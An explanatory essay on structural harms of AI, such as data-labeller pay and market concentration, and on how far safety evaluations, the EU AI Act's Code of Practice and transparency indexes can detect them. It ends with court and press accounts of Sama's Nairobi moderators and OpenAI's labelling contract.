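# Structural harms of AI systems and whether safety evaluations can detect them

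## What structural harm is and what a safety evaluation tests

Structural harm comes from the rules, incentives and power relations among many actors. In artificial intelligence, it includes effects of how companies build, sell and use AI systems, such as low pay for the people who label training data or the dependence of small firms on one dominant platform. These effects can occur even when every system works as its makers intended and nobody has done anything wrong. Safety evaluations are tests that help developers and regulators judge whether a system is safe to release or keep in use, and they mostly examine one model or product at a time. How well they can detect structural harm depends on what the harm consists of and what the tests compare.

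The market for cheap phones in 2026 is a small example of structural harm. AI companies bought up high-speed memory for their data centres, which raised the price of memory for everyone else. The research firm Omdia estimated that memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in the first quarter of the year (Rao, *Thanks, AI companies*, 2026). The market researcher IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025 (GeekRadar, *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million*, 2026). Some of that fall is presumably phones whose price has risen past $200, but that doesn't help a buyer with $150 to spend. No AI model malfunctioned, and nobody needed to intend harm to poor buyers. A safety test of any one model would find nothing wrong, because the shortage comes from the combined purchases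 of many companies.

### Structural violence and structural injustice

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung gave an influential form to the idea that a social arrangement can injure people without anyone attacking them. Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as the cause of the difference between what people could achieve physically and mentally and what they do achieve. What they could achieve depends on the knowledge and resources of the time. A death from tuberculosis today therefore counts as violence, because the medicine to prevent it exists, while a death from the disease in the eighteenth century may have been unavoidable and so would not count. Galtung called violence personal or direct when a person does the injuring, and structural when no such person exists. His example of structural violence is a million husbands keeping a million wives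 in ignorance, which he contrasts with the personal violence of one husband beating his wife.

Galtung deliberately defined violence by its consequences. Western ethics and law tie guilt to intention, and he thought an ethics aimed at intended violence would end up "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose". His definition requires someone to judge what was possible. Galtung admitted that this is hard for anything beyond bodily health, and he relied on rough consensus. By that standard, a shortfall in literacy counts because people almost everywhere value literacy, while a shortfall in Christianity does not. Safety evaluations have the same difficulty because they also have to compare what is with something that might have been.

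Iris Marion Young, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, explained in more detail how decent conduct can add up to such a result. Her example in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) is Sandy, a tenant who lives in a city building with her two children. A developer has bought the building and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat nearer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall cost too much, and the ones she can afford are so far away that she decides to buy a car. She applies for a housing subsidy, but the wait is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job. Then she finds that she must deposit three months' rent, as landlords typically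 require. She has already spent her savings on the down payment for the car, so she faces homelessness.

Nobody in the story breaks the law or treats Sandy badly, and she has made no foolish choice. Her situation isn't simply bad luck either, because anyone who knows how such a city's housing market works could predict that many people will end up in it. Renters, home buyers, mortgage lenders, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners each pursue their own business within accepted rules, and together their actions produce the shortage. Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), defines structural injustice as a condition in which social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power or wide opportunities.

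Under the usual model of responsibility, which Young called the liability model, people identify an agent whose voluntary act caused the harm, then blame that agent or demand compensation. Young wanted to keep this model for cases such as a landlord who discriminates or lets a building rot. It is little help with the shortage itself, because no one can separate the effect of one condominium purchase from the effects of thousands of others. Young therefore added a second model, which she called political responsibility in 2003 and later the social connection model. Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to the process, including Sandy, shares a responsibility to change it, though they may not be to blame for it. This is a responsibility for future intervention, and it leaves people wide discretion over how to act but requires them to act with others. Young answered the complaint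 that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything by saying that people can weigh their part by their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change.

Young argues that the normal state of affairs may itself be the problem, whereas the liability model treats that state as acceptable and defines harm as a departure from it. An evaluation that compares a new system with current practice will likewise rate the system harmless if it merely continues an unjust practice.

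Young also held that people often cannot trace a particular part of the outcome to their own actions. Browne (2024), in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, goes further and proposes untraceability as the defining characteristic of structural injustice. Detection is still possible, because Browne rules out only tracing the injustice to agents at fault. An investigator can still trace an outcome to an arrangement, as Sandy's last obstacle can be traced to a deposit rule that most landlords share. Sankaran (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, gives a reason to examine arrangements: some morally important features of society arise only at large scale, and a judge who considers agents and their acts one by one will miss them.

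A structural harm need not be an injustice. In *Structural Harm, Structural Injustice, Structural Repair*, Wolff (2024) gives the example of a town whose residents heat their homes with fallen wood from the forest and together pollute the air they all breathe, which harms everyone and profits nobody. Wolff suggests that a structural harm most clearly becomes an injustice when it falls on people who are already disadvantaged, and by that standard the phone shortage is arguably an injustice. He also welcomes the fact that Young's definition requires only the threat of deprivation. Sandy's position would be unjust even if a cousin took her in at the last minute, but an evaluation that counts only incidents would record nothing.

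The political theorist Maeve McKeown accepts much of this but thinks Young doesn't hold powerful people responsible enough. *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (McKeown, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is pure when nobody intends it, can foresee it or can remedy it. It is avoidable when the outcome is foreseeable and some agents could remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit. McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable because the housing shortage is thoroughly documented and remedies exist. She cites a legal aid programme in the South Bronx that ran from 2005 to 2008 and prevented eviction in 86% of its cases. She calls sweatshop labour deliberate, since multinational clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap. She doubts that any pure cases exist, but considers climate change the most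 likely candidate.

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown never defines injustice and does too little to analyse intention, on which her deliberate category rests. The second objection matters in practice, because outsiders can often show that a company knew of a harm and could have stopped it, but much less often that it wanted the harm to continue. The avoidable category requires less proof, and Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply it to AI evaluation itself. Benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to rank models, steer money and prestige towards well-funded laboratories and away from, for example, work on less widely represented languages. No single actor created this competition and most participants mean well, but Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because the large laboratories could change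 the rules. McKeown's definitions also give evaluation a moral role that she does not dwell on, because once someone publishes evidence that an outcome is coming, those with the power to prevent it can no longer claim that they could not have known.

### Structural risk from AI

Young and McKeown write about harm that some group already suffers. Researchers on AI governance came to the subject by asking what might cause future disasters. They commonly sorted risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes. They drew a comparison with the railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast,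 all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to cause the war, although the trains ran as designed. They therefore added a structural perspective, which considers how technology shapes the incentives and competition around it and how these shape the technology in turn.

AI's effect on structure can be dangerous even if no AI system takes part in the final harm. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missile launchers, a state might lose that confidence and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war could involve no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave its likelihood open. They also mention more everyday mechanisms, including markets that tip towards monopoly because AI gives larger firms an advantage, and a loss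 of privacy as data become cheaper to collect and sell.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the influence of structure on AI with the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that more or better engineers might have helped, but say the career and market pressures would have remained. They compare the crash to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

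Structure is hard to treat as a separate category because nearly every harm has structural causes if one goes back far enough. The Uber crash looks like an accident with incentives behind it. Fraud with a freely available language model is misuse, but norms of publication and reputation led researchers to release the model. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, argues that structure is primarily a perspective on causes and need not be a separate category, so the same event can be an accident and have structural causes. On this reading, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much the structural causes of a given risk matter and how far a change in incentives would reduce it. The post's author later went further, writing in a comment that the abstraction mostly adds confusion because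 things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture.

The reply answers the objection, but "structural" means little until someone names the arrangement and says what would change if the arrangement did. A usable rule follows from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's reasoning. A harm is structural to the degree that changing any one participant's behaviour would barely affect it, while changing the rules or incentives would reduce it. By that rule the Uber crash is a mixed case, since one engineer, by insisting, might have kept the brake on. The rule needs a qualification for dominant companies, because when one participant sets the terms for all the others, changing its conduct also changes the rules.

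### What a safety evaluation does

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how a directed safety test works. Evaluators pick a target, such as a risk of harm, and translate it into something observable. They then measure that and judge the result against a standard of what is good, fair or safe enough.

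A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot makes fraud easier first has to choose a unit of analysis, the thing under examination, which here is the chatbot. The measure might be the number of convincing scam letters that a volunteer can write in an hour with the chatbot. Other volunteers do the same task without it for comparison. The threshold is the increase beyond which the developer will add safeguards or hold back the release.

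Each of these choices can make an evaluation miss a structural harm. If the unit is the chatbot, the test leaves out the pay of the people who labelled its training data. A measurement taken over an hour will not show how an occupation changes over five years. A threshold set for each user can pass an effect that is tiny for one person but large across a hundred million. Weidinger and colleagues note that some harms are hard to detect in individual interactions but stand out at the level of a whole system. They also argue that evaluation is never neutral, because someone has to decide what to measure and what result counts as good.

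Risk assessments and audits have a wider scope than safety evaluations. A risk assessment identifies possible harms, judges how likely and how severe they are, and decides on measures. An audit, often carried out by an outsider, examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Either may include safety evaluations and may cover a company's records and decisions as well as its software.

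Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations into three layers by how much context they include, using misinformation as a running example. At the capability layer, evaluators test the system and its components, such as by measuring how often a model states falsehoods. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system, because a falsehood does damage only if someone believes it, which depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, such as changes in public trust in news once millions of people read generated text. A model can do well at one layer and badly at another. Weidinger and colleagues want results from all three, but most of the evaluations they found in 2023 were at the capability layer.

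Structural harm fits best in the systemic layer, which is also where measurement is hardest. Economies are noisy, many things change at once, and the effects may not show until after release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies as early substitutes for measurement. Their systemic layer deals mainly with how an AI system affects the world around it, which is only one of the two directions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished. In the other direction, the surroundings shape the system, as when pressure led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake. Data labour, the human work of writing, labelling and rating training data, also fits the scheme poorly because much of the harm occurs before a finished system exists. Weidinger and colleagues do list unfair pay for annotators among the harms of generative AI, and they propose surveys and interviews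 to study how harmful material affects annotators. Such a study has to start from the workplace, and testing the model's answers cannot replace it.

### Ten contractors and one low wage

Even an evaluator who looks in the right place can get the wrong answer from a comparison that works well elsewhere. The standard way to measure an effect is to observe the world with a thing and without it, and to take the difference. Suppose that a developer buys labelled data from ten contractors. Each employs 100 people for 40 hours a week and pays them $2 an hour, in a city where a basic living requires $5. The contractors are interchangeable. They pay the same, each can take on more staff, and the developer gives its orders to whoever charges least. (The figures are invented.)

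An evaluator now asks how much the first contractor affects wages. If that contractor closes, the other nine take over its orders and its workers, still at $2 an hour, so its effect is zero. The same is true of each of the other nine, so the ten effects add up to zero. Yet 1,000 people each earn $3 an hour less than they need, a total shortfall of $120,000 per 40-hour week.

| Situation | Hourly wage | Weekly shortfall for 1,000 workers |
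|---|---|---|
| All ten contractors operate | $2 | $120,000 |
| One contractor closes | $2 | $120,000 |
| One contractor raises pay to $5, and its orders go to the others | $2 | $120,000 |
| The developer requires $5 in every contract and covers the cost | $5 | $0 |

The arithmetic is correct. With-and-without comparisons work for most drugs because treating one patient does not affect the next. Here the contractors respond to one another, which statisticians call interference, and the other nine immediately fill any gap. The case of the single contractor that raises its pay shows why good intentions do not help either. Only a comparison between the two purchasing rules reveals the shortfall, and it requires the evaluator to treat the whole supply chain as the unit of analysis.

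Simply removing all ten contractors together would not work, because the workers would then have no wage at all and the contractors would look beneficial by comparison. Whether they are beneficial depends on what else was possible, which is Galtung's difficulty again. The $5 in the example also reflects a judgement about what people need.

The result would be different if one contractor employed half the city's labellers, or if the others had no room to grow. Closing that contractor would then change wages, and the ordinary comparison would detect the change. The more interchangeable the participants are, the less a test of any one of them can show. Likewise, if ten AI chatbots give much the same answers, an evaluator who withdraws one will find that its users move to another and little changes, however large the combined effect of the ten.

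### Three questions about detection

To say that an evaluation "detects" a structural harm can mean several things, and an evaluation may manage one of them and fail at the rest. Three questions keep them apart:

1. Does the evaluation register the outcome?
2. Does it trace the outcome to the arrangement that produces it?
3. Does it do so in time for someone to act?

In the contractors' city, a test of the finished model does not detect the low pay, because a model whose labellers earned $2 an hour can answer as well as one whose labellers earned $5. A wage survey detects the low pay but does not by itself trace it to a cause, and a reader might blame ten greedy contractors or a poor city. To trace it, an investigator would need the contracts, or a comparison with a developer that buys on other terms. Tracing requires evidence that different rules would have led to a different result, but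 it does not require a culprit. That evidence is easier to get when the rules vary from place to place or change at a known date.

Whether a finding comes in time depends on who can act on it and until when. The developer in the example can change the wage most easily before it signs the next round of contracts. A newspaper investigation two years later might accurately describe the wage and its cause, and it could still help whoever holds the job by then, but it would come too late for the workers who had already left. Researchers disagree about whether such investigations are part of safety evaluation. The three questions apply to any investigator, whether a developer's own test team, an outside auditor, a court or a reporter.

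## What developers of the largest models must assess and what they report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess "systemic risk" and keep it at an acceptable level. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act's definition ties systemic risk to what a model can do, so it leaves out most of what a reader of Young might expect it to include, such as low pay in the supply chain or one firm's hold over a market.

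### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, for instance through the companies that build on the model. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same term for different risks, which arise from very large online platforms and need not involve an advanced model.

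The words "specific to" exclude many risks. If a model can help a novice make a nerve agent and weaker models cannot, the risk is specific to high capability. Biased wording in job advertisements arguably isn't, however many people read it, because much weaker models produce it too.

A model's reach can help determine whether the law covers it. Article 51 of the Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate other models whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent. *Recital 111*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives significant market impact "due to its reach" as a reason to treat a model as risky. A popular model can therefore come under these rules partly because many people use it, but its developer then has to look only for risks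 specific to high capability.

### From a list of risks to a decision

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer as full signatories and xAI as a partial one. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed when the index was written. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and developers have risked penalties for breaking them since August 2026.

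Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Suppose that the worry is a criminal gang using the model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer has no choice about including this, because cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are:

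- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For the hospital case, the developer writes a scenario of how the attack might go. It then gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, and tests what the model can do. It uses these to work out how harm could come about and to estimate how likely and how severe it would be. It compares the result with tiers it has defined by model capabilities, and adds a safety margin for errors in the tests. The developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, with the results, the reasons for going ahead and at least five random samples from each relevant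 evaluation. It keeps monitoring the model after release.

This works well for risks that arise from the model's abilities. For other risks, the Code has a more open procedure. Signatories must also list other possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on a set of examples that includes privacy, discrimination, the environment, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They then keep only the risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. A developer must therefore consider concentration of power, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and assess it no further.

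If a developer decides that a structural harm meets the definition, the Code gives it useful freedom in assessing the risk. The developer may judge the risk by something other than capability tiers where those don't suit. It can also interview outsiders, survey the public and consult communities, including vulnerable groups. This procedure could deal with some structural harms quite well.

### Where labour, market power and data collection could enter

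The Code's examples do not include labour conditions. The closest category is fundamental rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to fair and just working conditions. But data labellers' pay would be hard to fit within the definition. A developer could pay labellers the same for work on a weak model as on a strong one. Their pay results from a purchasing contract, whereas the Code deals with risks "stemming from the model". Many labellers also live outside the EU, which makes it hard to show an effect on the EU market.

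Some of the Code's measures create work of this kind. Its first example of a safety measure is filtering and cleaning training data, some of which people do. Wan and colleagues point out that developers may also use human-produced data specifically to curb risky behaviour in models. A step that lowers systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, can therefore add to labour that the assessment leaves out. Signatories may review their training data as part of the analysis, but the Code's example of such a review is a search for signs of poisoning or tampering.

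Market power is more likely to fit the definition. The Code's list of examples includes concentration of power and economic security, and its possible sources of risk include the number of businesses and people who use the model. A developer whose model is far more capable than its rivals might accept that customers come to depend on it for that reason, which would fit the definition. If five models are about equally good, each developer can reply that its own model makes little difference. The Code also suggests market analyses, but its example is an analysis of what other models can do. An analysis of which businesses could afford to leave their supplier would be more relevant.

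The list also includes privacy and the protection of personal data. A model's ability to piece together a stranger's home address from scattered posts plausibly qualifies, because that takes a capable model. Collecting the posts usually doesn't qualify, because a company could gather the same data for a much weaker advertising model. The AI Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the Code. Outsiders can examine the summary, but the requirement doesn't oblige developers to assess how collecting the data affects people.

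There is a reasonable case for keeping the definition narrow. A team that can test whether a model helps with weapons may know little about wages or competition, and other EU laws complement the Code, according to its drafters. Competition and data protection authorities already handle some of these harms, but it is harder to say which of them would be responsible for low pay in another country.

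One provision has the same weakness as the single-contractor comparison. If a developer shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, it doesn't have to give independent evaluators the access after release that the Code otherwise requires for that risk. Subject to other conditions, the reference can be a model that was already on the market before July 2025. This makes sense for weapons, because if the old model gave no real help, a similar one probably won't either. It offers little reassurance about harms that many similar models cause together, because the similarity contributes to the harm.

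The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, uses the term "systemic risks" for two subjects: effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking in people who rely heavily on AI. Neither is among the Code's four compulsory risks, and both are closer to structural harm than those four are, because they can build up while every system works as intended. The first full edition, in January 2025, had a longer list that included market concentration, privacy and the environment. Even in that edition, the labour market risks concerned jobs that AI may change or replace, not the people who label training data.

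Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads that review, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter, so the difference can hardly come from opposing schools of thought. Unlike the reviewers, the Code's drafters had to work within a legal definition.

### What developers publish

Much of what a developer tells the AI Office need not become public, and Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from these companies. Outsiders depend mostly on what a company chooses to publish when it releases a model, often in a system card, a document that reports the model's evaluations.

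In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published at release and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from people independent of the developer. Their categories come from a taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and colleagues (2023), which separates two levels of evaluation. Base-level evaluations examine a system apart from any particular use, including the resources and work that went into it. Evaluations at the level of people and society examine what happens once the system is in use, such as changes in trust, inequality, employment or the concentration of authority.

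Reuel and colleagues covered only the seven base-level categories. For each one, a report scored 0 if it did not mention the category, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely (for example, by saying that the company checks for bias), 2 if it gave concrete results but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the results in context. The team adapted these rules for environmental and financial costs, where the evidence is hardware or energy use. The average scores for four large developers show how uneven the reporting is.

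| Category | Example of what a report might contain | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | Harmful associations in the model's answers | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | Rates of hate speech | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | Results for different groups of people | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | Power use and carbon emissions | 0.00 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
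| Privacy and data protection | Leaks of memorised personal data | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | Cost of computing | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and working conditions | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Across all developers, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Release-time averages were 0.36 for government bodies, 0.56 for industry and 0.77 for academia, so the overall first-party figure probably includes some reports that developers published after release. The scores measure only the level of detail, so a company that thoroughly described appalling working conditions would get a 3.

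The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is partly due to how the team gathered its sources. They searched for outside papers by category and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias was included because it had evaluated bias. In contrast, they scored developers' release reports on all seven categories, including those a report never mentioned. The comparison shows that outsiders publish careful work on subjects that developers pass over, but it doesn't show that a typical outsider is three times as thorough as a typical company.

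Data and moderation labour appeared in 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8.06%), and third parties had published almost nothing on it either. Unlike bias, working conditions can't be seen in a model's answers. Reuel and colleagues conclude that outside researchers need developers to disclose information such as how many labellers worked on which tasks and in which countries.

The study's limited scope makes its low scores more concerning, if anything. The team chose the base level because developers control the matters it covers and can often assess them without knowing how anyone will use the model. The scores therefore describe the part of social impact that is easiest for a developer to report. The study left out most of the structural harms in Weidinger and colleagues' systemic layer, such as lasting dependence on a supplier or a loss of public trust. It did cover data labour, but developers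 reported almost nothing about it.

### Hard to measure or convenient to omit

Reuel and colleagues find that some scores are low because nobody knows how to measure the harm, and others because companies know how but choose not to. Environmental costs are their clearest example of the second, because developers used to report them. Reports released in the second and third quarters of 2022 averaged at least 2 for environmental costs. The average had fallen to 0.18 by the third quarter of 2025, even though scores for bias and sensitive content recovered in that quarter. The 2022 averages cover only nine models, and the mix of developers has since changed, but successive models from the same company also show declines. For example, Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its latest release.

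Emissions are hard to measure because the carbon emitted per unit of electricity depends on where the data centre is, and one interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even disclose its zip code. But these obstacles could explain why reporting got worse only if they had grown. Another interviewee, from a company, gave a simpler reason, which was that the environment had become a touchy subject and "companies don't want to make themselves look bad".

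That remark comes from one of ten interviews the team held in September 2025 with people at commercial and non-profit developers. Ten people can't represent an industry, and few of them came from outside Europe and North America. The interviews are most useful for understanding developers' motives, which published reports don't cover. One interviewee explained that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Several said that sensitive content got the most attention because a chatbot that produces abuse can embarrass the company that sells it.

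Each of the two explanations partly applies to bias. One interviewee said bias depends too much on context to be tested adequately, while another admitted that their company played it down because of the political climate. Outsiders have evaluated bias in detail, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole reason.

Reuel and colleagues list data labour, along with privacy, among the subjects that are hard to measure because reliable methods are lacking. That seems right for some aspects of data labour. To find out whether months of reading violent text have damaged workers' health, a researcher needs access to the workers, their trust and probably a comparison group. Hourly pay, location and contract terms are easier to obtain because a payroll department has them on file, though it may be the contractor's department rather than the developer's. A developer that has never asked its contractor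 for this information could close much of the gap in its records by requiring the contractor to report it under their next contract.

Rules seem to change what companies examine. Wan and colleagues report that Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, in line with the Code's list of compulsory risks. Labour and concentration of power are not on that list, so companies face no comparable pressure to examine them. Some disclosures also go beyond what developers usually publish about effects after release. Wan and colleagues mention an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that covers effects on users' mental health. OpenAI can study its users from its own records.

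### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index by Wan and colleagues addresses the same problem by measuring what each developer discloses about its models, from the resources used to build them to the effects of their use. The 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and the consequences. The team, mostly at American universities, asked 23 companies for reports and scored 13. Seven of those supplied their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then contest the results, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

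The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Secrecy explains only part of that fall, because the team had also rewritten the test and the group of companies had changed. Of the indicators, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many of the new versions were deliberately stricter. All four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored below the average. Based on the reported changes, the nine companies that appeared in both years fell by an average of only five or six points. Seven of them fell, including Mistral by 37 points and Meta by 29, while IBM gained 31 and Writer 16.

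Cases where a company stopped disclosing something it used to disclose are better evidence of a retreat. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its energy use and its carbon emissions. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

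The index supports Reuel and colleagues on the environment. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information. Google cited the lack of industry-wide standard methods, but Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training Llama 4. A standard method would make such figures easier to compare, but a company can publish an estimate and its assumptions without one.

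IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest result in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A range that wide makes it hard to argue that openness is impossible in this business. Wan and colleagues think customers explain part of the gap. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products, so they have reason to ask where its data came from. Data workers don't have that leverage because they don't buy the models.

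The index gives a point to developers that disclose how they compensate the people behind their five largest sources of new human-made data, where those people are and what protections they have. A neighbouring indicator covers the instructions those workers receive. IBM earned both points, since it scored on every indicator about inputs. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned neither. As with Reuel and colleagues' scores, the index awards the point for disclosure, so a company could earn it while paying these workers badly.

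Disclosure by one company reveals little about why data workers are paid poorly. If several developers published their terms, an investigator could compare their purchasing rules, as in the example of the ten contractors. For now, outsiders learn about data workers' pay and treatment largely from the workers themselves, and from the reporters and courts that have heard their accounts.

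## The workers who label training data: Sama in Nairobi and Scale AI's Outlier

Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi, supplied workers to both OpenAI and Meta. Some of those workers talked to reporters and later went to court, so outsiders know more about Sama than about most data-labelling companies. Scale AI, an American competitor, gives tasks to far more people through Outlier, a website for contractors working from home. Workers for both companies have complained about pay and conditions.

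### From the client to the worker

A company that needs labelled data decides what kind it wants, writes the instructions and agrees a price, often hourly, with a contractor. The contractor hires workers, pays them out of that price and organises their shifts. The workers read passages or watch clips and choose a category for each one.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, which also sold data labelling. Moderators decide whether posts stay up, whereas labellers produce examples that a model learns from, but the daily work is similar. In 2023 a group of moderators described the job under oath to Kenya's labour court, and Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) reproduces long passages from their statements.

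One of them, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, was living in Ethiopia in April 2019 when she learned that Sama wanted Amharic-speaking call centre agents in Nairobi. The salary was $500 or more, and successful applicants had to be ready to move within ten days. Her letter of offer called the job "Content Moderator", a term she didn't know. She says she found out what the job involved only in training, after she had moved.

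Her instructions were to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video before deciding, and to average no more than 60 seconds per item. She says she had to get through 500 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 58 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. At 1,000 items a day, watching the required 30 seconds of a video would take longer than the total time available for it.

The two sides disagree about who set these terms. Mahlet told the court that Meta controlled the software, the standards, the number of moderators, their pay and the counselling. Meta has told the court that it had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Its lawyers have also argued that Sama accepts full responsibility as the employer, according to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others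 v Motaung & 186 others* (2024).

The moderators had little power to change their working conditions, whoever set them. According to Sama's induction slides, the initial contract lasted one year, and renewal depended on performance and the needs of the business. Many moderators came from other African countries, and their permits to stay in Kenya depended on the job. One said that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from discussing her work even with her family. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Meta, and about 260 people stood to lose their jobs. They told the court that Meta had instructed its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. If that is true, they couldn't leave one employer for another, as workers normally can when employers compete.

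The Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that this has effectively put it on Meta's side rather than the workers'. That is an opinion, but any country that competes for such contracts has an incentive to side with the companies.

### OpenAI's order for toxic text

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported on the contracts in TIME in January 2023, using company documents, payslips and interviews with four workers.

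OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 of that, depending on seniority and performance. They told Perrigo they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, and all four said the work had scarred them mentally.

Sama gave different figures of 70 passages per shift and between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax. It also said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits and the pay of team leaders and quality analysts, so the gap between the two rates was not all profit. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty. Even if both replies are accurate, neither company appears to have taken responsibility for checking that the arrangement worked for the labellers.

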